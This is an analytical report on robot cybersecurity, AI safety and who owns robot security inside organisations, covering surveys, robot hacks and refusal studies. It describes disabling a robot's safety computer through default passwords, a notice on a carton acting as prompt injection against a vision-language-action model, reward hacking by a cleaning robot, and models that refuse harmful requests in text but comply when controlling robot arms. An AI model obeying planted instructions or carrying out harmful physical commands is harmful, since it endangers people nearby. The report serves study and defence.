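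The specialists presented their work to both professions. The *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) lists talks between 2016 and 2020 at security conferences such as Black Hat and at robotics meetings such as ROSCon. The specialists also built a database of robot vulnerabilities, a system for scoring their severity, and practice environments for training engineers.

*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration of how weak security can defeat a working safety system. A mobile transport robot had a small dedicated safety computer that cut power to the motors if its laser scanners detected anything too close. The robot's own Wi-Fi network and the safety computer both had default passwords, so an attacker could log in, download the safety program, edit it to ignore the scanners and upload it again. The scanners would still detect a person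 in the robot's way, but the robot would no longer stop. The same method could disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

In their book, Zhu and colleagues argue that robot makers give security low priority because robots are hard enough to build without it, and because makers concentrate on reliability and safety and are under pressure to get their robots to market. Zhu and colleagues also write that roboticists' education hardly covers security.

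Most of this research concerned messages, passwords and software. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) discusses attacks on the link between a surgeon's console and a surgical robot, and concludes that commands must arrive unaltered. Mayoral-Vilches lists 16 notable robot hacks from 2014 to 2022, including ransomware for industrial arms and a flaw that let an attacker control a company's robots remotely. None of the 16 targets a robot's AI model. His list is not exhaustive, and the book by Zhu and colleagues does have a section on the vulnerabilities of AI-enabled robots. But few robots then had a model that could follow written instructions.

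### What roboticists reported about their own security

Mayoral-Vilches also reports surveys of four robotics communities, carried out in 2019 and 2020.

| Community | Replies | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| ROS users (2019) | 52 | 73% thought they had invested too little in security; 26% ran network assessments or security audits; 36% used defences specific to robots; 9% had seen an attack |
| Users of PX4, flight software for drones (2020) | 11 | 27% had seen a security issue; 81% would pay for security |
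| ROS-Industrial, a network for factory use of ROS (2020) | 23 to 55, depending on the question | 93% thought someone could hack their robot |
| European Robotics Forum (2020) | Not stated | 86% held robot makers or integrators responsible for cyber-incidents; 14% held the end user responsible |

In the survey results, 36% of respondents used robot-specific security measures, so nearly two-thirds did not. Most relied on firewalls and network segmentation, which keep outsiders away from the robot but do little once someone is inside the network. Mayoral-Vilches later mentions a "lack of robot-specific security measures (36%)", as if 36% had none, and *Robot cybersecurity, a review*, a summary posted for ROS users, repeats the phrase.

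These samples are small and made up of people who chose to answer. Even if the 52 ROS users had been a random sample, the 26% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that eleven replies about PX4 support no general conclusion. Alias Robotics, which specialises in robot security, also has a commercial interest in the findings. It presented the first ROS results jointly with the Austrian institute Joanneum Research, according to *Robot Security Survey updates and first results*. Mayoral-Vilches has worked for Alias Robotics, and it partly funded his research.

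However, an earlier survey by a separate group gave similar results. Quarta and colleagues wrote to 50 experts in industrial robotics and received 20 answers. Of those, 76% had never had a professional security assessment, so 24% had, close to the 26% among ROS users. More than half did not consider a cyberattack a realistic threat, and about 60% had customised their robots' safety measures. Both samples are small, but together they make it likely that security testing was uncommon among roboticists in those years.

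*DevSecOps in Robotics* (Mayoral-Vilches, García-Maestro et al., 2021) proposed making security part of everyday robot development. Software companies used to pass a program from developers to testers and then to the people who ran it. DevOps merges these jobs into a continuous cycle of small releases, and DevSecOps adds security work at each stage. Before writing code, a robotics team would list the ways someone might attack the robot. Tools would then scan the code for known types of mistakes and feed it random input to see whether it crashes, and testers would try to break in. Once the robot was in use, the team would monitor it and might pay outsiders who reported flaws.

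Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to formalise this for robotics. They left unresolved a conflict with functional safety, which requires engineers to work out how each change affects the safety of the whole machine. A team that releases changes constantly may not have time for that. The same conflict arises when a developer retrains a robot's model every few weeks.

Their process could in principle include a VLA model, since a team can list threats to a model as easily as threats to a network, but the paper mentions machine learning only as a way to find flaws in code. They also adopt a definition of security as software not putting data or computers "at risk of unauthorized access", and the notice on the carton involves none. Mayoral-Vilches's thesis defines security more broadly, as the environment not disturbing the robot's operation. This would cover the notice,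 but the same entry then describes security in terms of unauthorised access and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

The specialism had inherited from office IT the assumption that an attacker has to get into the system, by stealing a login, altering a message or breaking into a computer. Some later work is broader. *From bits to atoms*, for example, covers tampered controllers, false sensor signals and malicious instructions sent through the cloud. One defence it lists against malicious instructions is to track where each instruction came from, which is closer to what the warehouse robot needed.

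### AI safety: a cleaning robot that nobody attacked

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), one of the field's founding papers, illustrates each of its five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. AI safety might therefore have been expected to keep robots within its scope.

A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it is in the way of the quickest route (negative side effects). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). It has to decide whether a phone on the floor is rubbish, although it can't ask a person every time (scalable oversight). While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in a power socket (safe exploration). Behaviour it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

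Their treatment of side effects shows how closely they thought about the physical world. Let s₀ be the state of the office before the robot starts and sᵢ its state now. A designer could reduce the robot's reward in proportion to

d(sᵢ, s₀),

the distance between the two states. A broken vase increases the distance, so the robot has a reason to avoid breaking it. But the distance also increases when a person moves a chair, so the robot would have a reason to stop people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the robot's plan with what would happen if it did nothing. They pointed out that this has its own problem, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

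The distance measure also has to reflect what matters to people. In the warehouse, moving a carton a few metres to the exit would incur about the same penalty as moving it a few metres to a shelf, unless the measure gives extra weight to a blocked exit.

All five problems are accidents, which the paper defines as cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful, unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on security but were discussing "another class of problem". Near the end, the paper includes security in a list of related topics, with a one-line question about what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system. A footnote distinguishes security, which concerns attacks on a legitimate system (such as a criminal fooling a face-recognition program), from abuse, the next item in the list, which concerns attacks carried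 out with a system that the adversary controls.

By that footnote, the notice on the carton is a security problem, and an employee who tells a robot to drop a crate on a colleague is closer to abuse. Both were outside the paper's subject. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left them to others, but expected useful overlap between the topics.

Amodei and colleagues also knew that the cyber-physical systems community already combined safety and security for physical machines. They called its mathematical proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance system impressive. But little of that community's work had covered modern machine learning, where such proofs are often not feasible. A proof needs a precise statement of what the system should do, and nobody can write one for an instruction like "clean the office without breaking anything important".

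The cleaning robot remained hypothetical. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the side-effects problem into a small computer game, based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in which a program moves around a grid and should avoid changes it cannot undo. This made experiments easy to run and repeat, but the game did not include friction, cameras or people who might use sticky tape to fool a robot. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) described AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, while still calling *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* its landmark paper.

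AI safety research then turned to language models. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had considered systems that control machines much more dangerous than systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems. But after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the AI systems most people used were chatbots. These products were already failing in public use, and researchers could test them with just a keyboard.

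This shifted researchers from measuring harm as a change in the state of a room, as with the vase, to measuring it in text that a person or another model could read and rate. Developers could then train a chatbot on thousands of these ratings. The same approach produced text guards like those Karne and Balaji tested. It suits a system whose output is text, but it doesn't cover what happens in a room afterwards, such as what happens to a cat on the stove.

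The turn also led AI safety researchers to consider attackers. Users tried to talk chatbots into giving forbidden answers, so researchers took up red teaming and misuse, which Amodei and colleagues had left to others. At first they mostly considered attackers who typed their requests to the chatbot. As language models began to read web pages and use software tools, researchers also studied instructions hidden in that material, which are the nearest equivalent in AI safety to the notice on the carton.

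Refusal became a standard safeguard because a chatbot can decline almost any request without hurting anyone. The warning about the robot with the heavy box mattered little for chatbots, but it applies again to a VLA model that refuses halfway through a lift.

By 2024 the cleaning robot had become a teaching example. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells a version in which the robot knocks a towel over its own head so that it can't see the mess. Since then, researchers have returned to real robots with experiments like HazardArena, and developers have done so with tests like ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Many of the safeguards they try come from work on chatbots, where it was reasonable to assume that a harmful output would look harmful to whoever read it.

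## How separate are the three communities today?

The three professions may be less separate than their histories suggest, because AI safety researchers have returned to real robots and security specialists have studied robots since at least 2009. Many people who write about the security of robot foundation models think the professions are still far apart, but few have tried to measure how separate they are.

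### Who calls the work fragmented

In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) survey attacks on VLA models and defences against them. They find the literature scattered across four research communities "with limited cross-pollination": robotic learning, AI alignment, autonomous systems safety and adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs and training data that make a model fail. For example, they write that researchers who work on jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) have not systematically considered what changes when the model has a body.

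None of the four is cybersecurity as practised by the people who protect a company's computers. Adversarial machine learning comes closest, but someone can spend a career in it without configuring a firewall. If Li and colleagues left out the cybersecurity profession because they found little work from it, the division is even wider than they suggest.

The survey makes this claim in its introduction and gives no figures for it there, such as how often the communities cite one another. Survey writers also have a reason to call a literature scattered, because that makes a survey useful. Still, people who have read through a literature are well placed to notice who ignores whom. Ma and colleagues also complained, independently, that earlier work treats flaws in the model and flaws in the machine as two separate paradigms.

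In 2026, some researchers on AI safety forums called the subject neglected. They argue that most AI safety researchers think of a model that produces text or operates software, while roboticists who talk about safety usually mean collisions and excessive force. Some of them are founding an organisation to fill this gap, so they have a reason to describe it as large.

Neglect and fragmentation are separate problems, because the size of a field doesn't determine how closely its researchers work together. Neglect may already be easing. Li and colleagues describe how research on VLA safety has grown from a few jailbreak demonstrations to work on hidden triggers, monitoring of robots in use, and defences with mathematical guarantees. That growth doesn't show whether the researchers talk to one another.

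### Counting who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses counts to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies matters such as bias, privacy and accountability. It has no result for robots, but someone could apply its method to them. Its headline figures also show that readers need to interpret such counts carefully.

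The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. The study classified authors in the same way. It then built a network in which a line joins two people who have written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

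Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. However, this figure seems to omit half of the authors. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 2,328 (51%) were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and that the figure for ethics specialists was 68.2%. Let *S* be the number of collaborations between two safety specialists, *E* the number between two ethics specialists, and *X* the number between one of each. If nobody else counts, then

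*S* / (*S* + *X*) = 0.735 and *E* / (*E* + *X*) = 0.682.

It follows that *X* is 0.361 times *S*, and *E* is 0.773 times *S*. The share of collaborations within one camp is then

(*S* + *E*) / (*S* + *E* + *X*) = 1.773 / 2.134 = 0.831,

which is the published figure. The same calculation also reproduces their result for a second network, in which the points are papers instead of people. So the 83.1% apparently describes only people who had never mixed the two subjects in print.

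Those specialists do collaborate within their own camp more often than chance would predict. If the 1,233 safety specialists and 1,003 ethics specialists had picked co-authors at random, only about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one camp. But this result covers only specialists, not the field as a whole. The share of authors classed as mixed is also 51%, but this doesn't prove that half the field works on both subjects. A single matching term is enough to make an author mixed, and the ethics terms include "transparency", which many technical papers use.

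The abstract of Roytburg and Miller's paper says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics camps, but the results give this figure for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two camps. This is weak evidence that the link is fragile, because nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%.

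They also worked out how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors connects.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety specialists | Two ethics specialists | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If camp labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of cross-camp pairs would be within five steps of each other. The observed figure is 16.9%, which points to a barrier between the camps. But two ethics specialists are even less likely to be that close. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp pairs and the average for pairs within a camp is no longer statistically significant.

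*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the same two fields by what their papers discuss, and reports that 95.4% of the papers do not engage with the other field at all. But most papers in any field ignore most neighbouring fields, so we can't tell whether this divide is unusual without comparable figures for other pairs of fields.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for cybersecurity or robotics. Only one of Roytburg and Miller's 12 conferences, which contributed 112 papers, specialises in the security of machine learning, and none is a robotics conference. A researcher could repeat the count with the main security and robotics conferences added and new lists of terms. The benchmark would then change, because random pairing puts half of all collaborations within a group when there are two equal groups and a third when there are three. The new count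 would still miss many of the people who would have to cooperate in a real warehouse, since network administrators and safety engineers seldom publish papers.

### What each community's documents cover

Scope statements are indirect evidence because they show what a community considers its business. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science of general-purpose AI, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It names Gemini Robotics, GR00T N1 and OpenVLA as examples of general-purpose AI, so robot foundation models are formally within its scope. A short passage describes what VLA models can do and notes that researchers are still working on how to make them safe.

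However, none of the eight sections on particular risks is about robots. They cover topics including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. This is probably partly because the review concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it lists household work by robots among the things general-purpose AI cannot yet do. The review appeared in February 2026, three months before Nomagic announced its VLA systems at Brack.Alltron.

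*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that output "robotic actions", but it excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems. It sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, none of which is about robots. In one sentence, it recommends simulations to find out whether general-purpose vision models could help many people use and misuse autonomous drones. The drone in that case is the attacker's tool, unlike the robot in the warehouse, which belongs to the victim.

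In cybersecurity, the nearest equivalent is ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 edition, which also added techniques against AI agents. ATLAS covers attacks through physical objects. A copy kept by MISP, a threat-information sharing project, mentions disguises and patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts, which an attacker can use to "disrupt or degrade the model". The notice on the carton could probably be classified with these physical attacks or as prompt injection, the usual name for instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

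That entry covers the effect on the model, not how a machine then moves its arm. MITRE covers attacks on industrial equipment in a separate framework within its larger catalogue, ATT&CK. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE launches ATT&CK v18, expands ICS framework with new Asset objects* reports that the latest additions to that framework's list of equipment were firewalls, switches and the controllers of distributed control systems. A defender tracing an attack from the notice to the blocked exit would probably need both frameworks.

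MITRE has also written scenarios that let defenders rehearse attacks on AI, and the first ones include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot (MITRE, 2026). That is a sensible place to start, because far more organisations have a chatbot than a robot. But even without AI, physical machinery gets less attention than office computers. In *Protecting the Systems Behind Our Everyday* (2026), MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, names operational technology as an area that "receives too little attention".

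The robotics standards discussed earlier start from the machine, and *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) calls their conception of safety "narrow, hardware-focused". The standards still apply when a learned model controls the robot, since a limit on force applies whatever computes the movement. But engineers have no settled way to show that a model will choose the right movement, which decision safety requires. Robotics research can also overlook security. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and systems, names safety, recovery and continual adaptation in its summary of the field's challenges, but not security.

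None of these documents clearly excludes the notice from its scope, but each covers only part of the sequence of events from the tape on the carton to the blocked exit.

### Research that already crosses the lines

Some recent work is much less divided. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) used a robot to study a question from AI safety, whether models refuse harmful requests. They gave harmful instructions to seven leading language models and changed only how each model could respond. It could reply in text, write code to move a pair of robot arms, or use camera images to directly command the position of the robot's hand or the angle of each joint.

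The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18 to 25% once they controlled simulated robot arms, even when the researchers told them what the objects were. On the real arms, six models that commanded the hand's position refused 18% of 612 trials, close to the 19% in simulation. Three models that commanded the joints refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation, so the simulation was less reliable for them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. The result suggests that a model's refusals in text are a poor guide to what it will do when it controls a robot, although these are general-purpose models, not VLA models trained on robot demonstrations.

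*Inspect Robots* (2026) describes software for testing both the skill and the safety of models that control robots. Its developers tested six models on four instructions from Sun and colleagues. On the tasks that could endanger other people in the room, for example by starting a fire, no model refused more than 5% of the time. Skill is improving quickly. On ordinary tasks such as stacking bowls, OpenAI's Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers needed less than two days to set up each set of tests and run a first model, so a laboratory that already has robot arms can now do such testing in little time.

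Roboticists are also moving towards AI safety. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) argues that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it cannot finish its task, and should account for lasting physical effects. This is close to what Kim and colleagues call decision safety. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline* draws on all three professions. It combines engineers' reasoning about probabilities with "cybersecurity awareness", and lists attacks on a robot's perception alongside reward hacking, one of the problems Amodei and colleagues illustrated with their cleaning robot.

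AI safety has also borrowed from the other two communities. A companion to the Singapore Consensus, which Bengio and colleagues published in the same volume, sets out ten principles for AI agents. One is least privilege, the cybersecurity rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs. Another is interruptibility, which resembles the emergency stop in robotics. The contributors include Barez, who has argued that robots should have physical brakes and exclusion zones.

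The three communities therefore have some contact with one another, but most of this work joins only two of them, and work that joins all three seems rarer. Examples of cooperation are also easy to find by looking for them, so without a count nobody can say whether they are typical.

### Whether connected robots pose a new problem

Many security practitioners would deny that there is a gap to close. In IT Brew's *At CES, it was all about robotics, from AI to security*, Stu Solomon, who heads the cybersecurity company Human, says, "If it's got an IP address, it needs to be secured". (An IP address identifies a device on a network.) He adds, "These aren't challenges that we haven't seen before".

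He has a good case, because ordinary precautions such as changing passwords would have stopped many of the attacks that Denning et al. and Zhu et al. describe, and none of the 16 hacks on Mayoral-Vilches's list targeted an AI model. Robert Blumofe, chief technology officer of the internet company Akamai, told IT Brew that the AI in applications such as warehouse robots is almost always a specialised model, not a large language model. A robot with a specialised model would probably ignore a written notice taped to a carton. For a company that still uses its robots' default passwords, changing them is more urgent than guarding against such notices.

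Even prompt injection, in which a system treats data as instructions, has a precedent in cybersecurity. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

But the standard fix for this old problem depends on keeping the two apart, so it is not available for a model built like OpenVLA, which takes in the camera image and the operator's instruction together. Training can make the model less likely to confuse them but does not rule it out.

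Deral Heiland, who researches connected devices at the security company Rapid7, recommends segmentation, which means cutting a robot's connections to the rest of the network. This is sound advice against an attacker who wants to use the robot to reach other systems. Heiland also points out that each of these devices takes control data from an AI engine. If the engine runs on a server, cutting that connection disables the robot. Segmentation also does not block the notice, which reaches the model through the camera.

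Solomon's rule also barely covers people who are allowed to use the robot. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the harmful instructions arrived through the normal channel, so a password check would have let an authorised user send them all. Solomon's view holds for the network around the robot and for many robots now in use, but it is much weaker for decision safety, where the attacker may need neither a connection nor a stolen password.

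### Claiming work and drawing boundaries

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that each profession tries to hold a jurisdiction, a recognised right to handle a certain kind of problem. Its members support this claim with abstract knowledge, which they use to diagnose problems, reason about them and prescribe treatments. A profession usually expands by taking work from a neighbouring one. When new technology creates work that no profession holds yet, neighbouring professions may compete for it in the workplace, in law and in public opinion.

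The notice on the carton fits this account well. A cybersecurity specialist would diagnose untrusted input and recommend tighter control over what reaches the model. An AI safety researcher would diagnose a model that can't identify who is entitled to instruct it, and recommend more training. A robotics engineer would diagnose a hazard missing from the risk assessment and mark the floor by the exit as a forbidden zone. Each diagnosis is partly right, so none can displace the others. Competition also helps to explain why two professions claim the term "AI security", since the label attracts money and attention.

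It explains less well why a profession would decline work. Thomas Gieryn's idea of boundary-work, from a 1983 article, helps explain this. Gieryn studied how scientists describe science to separate it from whatever they want to keep out. He found that they draw the boundary in different places depending on whether they want to expand into someone else's territory, exclude rivals, or protect their independence, for instance by disclaiming responsibility for what others do with their results.

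Roytburg and Miller had to draw a line between AI safety and cybersecurity for their count. They told the language model that filtered their papers that work on making a system safe from traditional cybersecurity threats "is NOT AI Safety", but their list of safety terms includes jailbreaking, prompt injection and red teaming. Their count therefore treats attacks on a model as part of AI safety and excludes attacks on the computer that runs it. This line is reasonable for a study of AI ethics, but in a study of robots the same filter would discard a paper on the default passwords of a robot's safety computer.

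Solomon's rule about IP addresses puts every connected robot within cybersecurity. The researchers who call the subject neglected describe existing robot safety as a matter of collisions, which leaves room for a new field. Amodei and colleagues set a narrower scope in 2016 and left security to others. These may all be honest choices, because people with limited time have to leave something out.

Both theories explain a boundary after the fact better than they predict where it will fall, because almost any outcome fits one of them. A profession that claims the notice can be described as expanding its territory, and one that declines it as protecting itself from blame. The theories are more useful for deciding what to ask inside a particular company: who would gain staff and budget by taking on the robot's model, and who would have to answer for it after an accident.

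## Who owns the problem inside an organisation?

A warehouse robot with a VLA model is both an AI system and operational technology (OT). A company may have one person in charge of securing its AI and another in charge of securing its OT. Either of them, or neither, may think the robot is their responsibility.

In August 2026, a security engineer posting as RoboticsTehnologis on the Open Robotics forum asked people who run fleets of mobile warehouse robots whether they treat a compromised robot as a cybersecurity problem or purely as a matter of safety and uptime, and "Who owns it internally?" *Do warehouse AMR operators actually monitor their fleets for security in production?* received one reply, from someone who couldn't answer directly but invited the engineer to join a new effort to improve the security of ROS. We can't infer from this how companies are organised, since the people who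 know may never have seen the post. But the large surveys of companies don't cover who owns the problem either.

### What the surveys asked

The surveys cover the neighbouring subjects of AI in general and OT in general. Several include questions about the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who heads an organisation's cybersecurity.

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked who would be responsible for harm caused by AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports which teams protect AI systems. The main sources on operational technology (OT) are Fortinet's *2026 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report* (2026) and the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026).

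| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor | Question | Share naming the CISO or security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Over 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and new technology | ISACA, which sells training and credentials in AI risk | Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error? | 13% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals | Google, which also helped to write the questionnaire | Which team leads the protection of AI systems? | 53% |
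| Fortinet | Over 700 OT professionals | Fortinet, which sells OT security products | Who has ultimate responsibility for OT cybersecurity? | 40% |
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives, academics and people from government and civil society, including 316 CISOs | World Economic Forum | Which of these statements about OT security apply to you? (One was that the CISO is responsible for both IT and OT.) | 36% of those with OT |

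Both AI survey results could be true of the same company, although they seem to contradict each other, because the surveys asked about different kinds of responsibility. The Cloud Security Alliance asked who does the security work, and ISACA asked who answers for harm. If somebody dies because a warehouse's emergency exit was blocked, the security team may have run the filter on the robot's instructions, but the chief executive has to answer for the death. In ISACA's poll, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% named the chief information officer (CIO) or chief technology officer, and 20% did not know.

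The choice of respondents probably widened the difference. Everyone who answered the Cloud Security Alliance's survey worked in IT or security, so many were describing their own department.

The people who protect an AI system are often not the people who chose it. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*, which covers the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, reports that AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups share decisions about deployment, while protection falls mainly to security teams. When asked for their top concern, 52% of the survey's respondents chose data exposure, 12% chose damage to a model's integrity, and 10% chose poisoned training data. The notice on the carton exposes no data, so a security team focused on data exposure could sincerely claim to own AI security in the warehouse without having considered what the robot's camera might read.

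Other surveys suggest that ownership is in dispute, though it is hard to know how reliable they are. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security, reports that 73% of organisations had internal conflict over who owns the controls. NHI Mgmt Group's *Agentic AI breach risk is rising fast, but are controls keeping up?* gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders. "Conflict" could include departments competing for the budget as well as departments refusing the work, and these need opposite remedies.

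Estimates of how many companies have a dedicated AI security team differ even more. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) puts the share at 10%, with ordinary IT or security teams doing the work at the other companies. Microsoft's *The Security Transformation* puts it at 45%, with another 35% planning a team. Microsoft recommends "dedicated, cross-functional teams", so its respondents may have counted working groups whose members all have other jobs. Under a stricter definition, many of those companies would have no dedicated team.

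### Why Fortinet's figures seem to change

Trade coverage has made Fortinet's results look inconsistent. *The Realities of 'Firefighting' Mode*, an article for manufacturers, states that the CISO alone had ultimate responsibility for OT security at 60% of organisations in 2026, down from 69% in 2025. But BetaNews' *OT security becomes a board priority for enterprises* had reported the 2025 figure as 52%. Fortinet's own chart resolves the discrepancy. Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

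| Who has ultimate responsibility for OT cybersecurity (%) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISO or chief security officer | 16 | 34 | 38 | 52 | 40 |
| CIO | 19 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 20 |
| Chief technology officer | 4 | 5 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Chief operating officer or another top executive | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Vice-president or lower | 59 | 53 | 42 | 5 | 19 |

The 69% is the sum of the CISO and CIO rows for 2025 (52 + 17), and the 60% is the same sum for 2026 (40 + 20). Fortinet's text mentions both officers, but the trade article left one out. The figure for the CISO alone fell from 52% to 40%.

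The share of companies that left OT security to a vice-president or someone lower fell from 42% to 5% in one year, then rose to 19% the next. Large companies do not usually reorganise that quickly and then partly reverse the change a year later. A change in who answered the survey more likely explains much of the swing. Other answers also shifted sharply, with the share of respondents who rated their security processes at the highest level of maturity falling from 49% to 17%.

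Fortinet has interpreted both a rise and a fall in top executives' responsibility for OT security as progress. In 2025, one of its senior vice-presidents told BetaNews that the shift of responsibility to top executives showed companies taking OT security more seriously. In 2026, Fortinet attributed the partial reversal to maturity, arguing that executives had reduced the risk enough to delegate it again. Either explanation may be right, but a figure interpreted this way can't be used to measure progress.

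Respondents' plans are no better a guide. In 2025, 80% intended to move OT security under the CISO within twelve months, yet the CISO's share was lower a year later. In 2026, 81% had the same intention, although 40% had named the CISO or chief security officer as already responsible. If both questions went to everyone, at least

81% + 40% − 100% = 21%

of respondents planned to give the job to an office that, by their own account, might already have it. Some may have had a chief security officer and wanted to move the work to a CISO, but that is unlikely to explain all of them.

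With the CIO removed, Fortinet's 40% is close to the World Economic Forum's 36%. If both samples were random and all 804 of the Forum's respondents had OT, a gap of up to about 5 percentage points could arise by chance. The wording could also explain some of the difference. A company with one security chief for its factories and another for its offices would count towards Fortinet's figure but not the Forum's, which includes only companies where one person is responsible for both. The head of security is probably responsible for OT in roughly four out of ten organisations, at least among the kinds that answer such surveys.

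Many companies have no CISO to give the job to. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 662 technology leaders at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, and only 49% reported having one in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. A CISO who has the job may not be able to see all the equipment. In 23% of the organisations Fortinet surveyed, the central security team could see only about half of the OT systems. The World Economic Forum found that 20% of organisations with OT had a dedicated OT security team and 16% reported OT security issues to the board.

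None of these surveys included a question about who owns a robot's security. The World Economic Forum did ask which technologies would most affect cybersecurity over the next year, and 26% of respondents chose autonomous systems or robotics as one of up to three answers.

Nor can we work out the answer by combining the AI and OT results. Suppose the samples were comparable, with security leading on AI at 53% of companies and on OT at 40%. Security could then lead on both at anywhere from 0% of companies, if the two groups don't overlap, to 40%, if every company in the second group is also in the first. Even where security leads on both, nobody may have told the security team that a robot's model is included.

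### Five ways to assign the job

Companies that use or make robots can assign robot security to the CISO, a product security team, plant or safety engineers, an AI team, or a committee. The strengths and weaknesses below are mostly inferences from what each group normally does, because the surveys did not compare the groups' results.

A CISO's department is used to thinking about adversaries. It often has night staff, an incident procedure and some way of checking suppliers, so it would be a good choice for protecting the robot's logins, cloud connection and model files. Its instincts are less reliable when something physical is moving. The CISO of a healthcare company told Deloitte that the goal is to notice a compromised system as quickly as possible, contain it immediately and then remove the attacker. An analyst can contain a laptop by disconnecting it, but doing the same to a robot that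 depends on the cloud may leave it stopped with a crate in the air.

Deloitte argues that a CISO should coordinate AI risk management without owning all of the risk, because many of the decisions belong to other executives. This is sensible, though Deloitte sells advice on such matters, and it depends on the other executives accepting their share. A CISO who coordinates a robot's security but can't delay a model update takes the blame for problems they have no power to prevent.

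A manufacturer's product security team protects the product that customers buy, whereas the CISO's department mainly protects the manufacturer's own computers and data. At a robot manufacturer, the team can look for weaknesses during design, require signatures on model files, receive reports of flaws and send out fixes. It is the natural owner of any weakness that every copy of the robot shares, but it knows much less about each customer's building. It might test whether printed notices can redirect the robot, but it won't know that one customer has an emergency exit three metres from the conveyor. A warehouse operator that buys its robots will probably have no product security team, and how much it can leave to the manufacturer's team depends on how the companies have divided their duties.

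Plant and safety engineers know where the exit is. They carry out the risk assessment for the installation, and they can say whether an arm will hold its load or drop it when the power goes off. They can also mark off forbidden zones without understanding the model. Frequent updates are harder for them, because they are used to approving a machine once and reassessing it when someone alters it, and retraining changes the robot's behaviour without any physical alteration. Their failure rates also don't predict deliberate interference, such as someone using tape to disrupt the robot.

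An AI team is best placed to find out why the model obeyed the notice, and it is the only one of the five that could retrain the model. The HazardArena experiments showed that teaching a model to refuse harmful tasks can work well for the hazards they covered. But companies tend to judge AI teams by how often the robot completes its work, and a team that approves its own updates has a reason to interpret doubtful test results generously. The team may also have nobody on call on a Sunday. An operator that buys a finished system may have no AI team, or one that works only with chatbots and sales forecasts.

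Organisations usually give a problem that crosses departments to a committee. A monthly meeting of security, safety, AI and operations staff works well for deciding whether to buy a robot or which tests a new model must pass before use. It can also bring together facts that no single department has, such as where the exit is and that the model reads labels. But it is poorly suited to dealing with a robot that is misbehaving at three in the morning. Members can also each leave a meeting believing that someone else will do the work.

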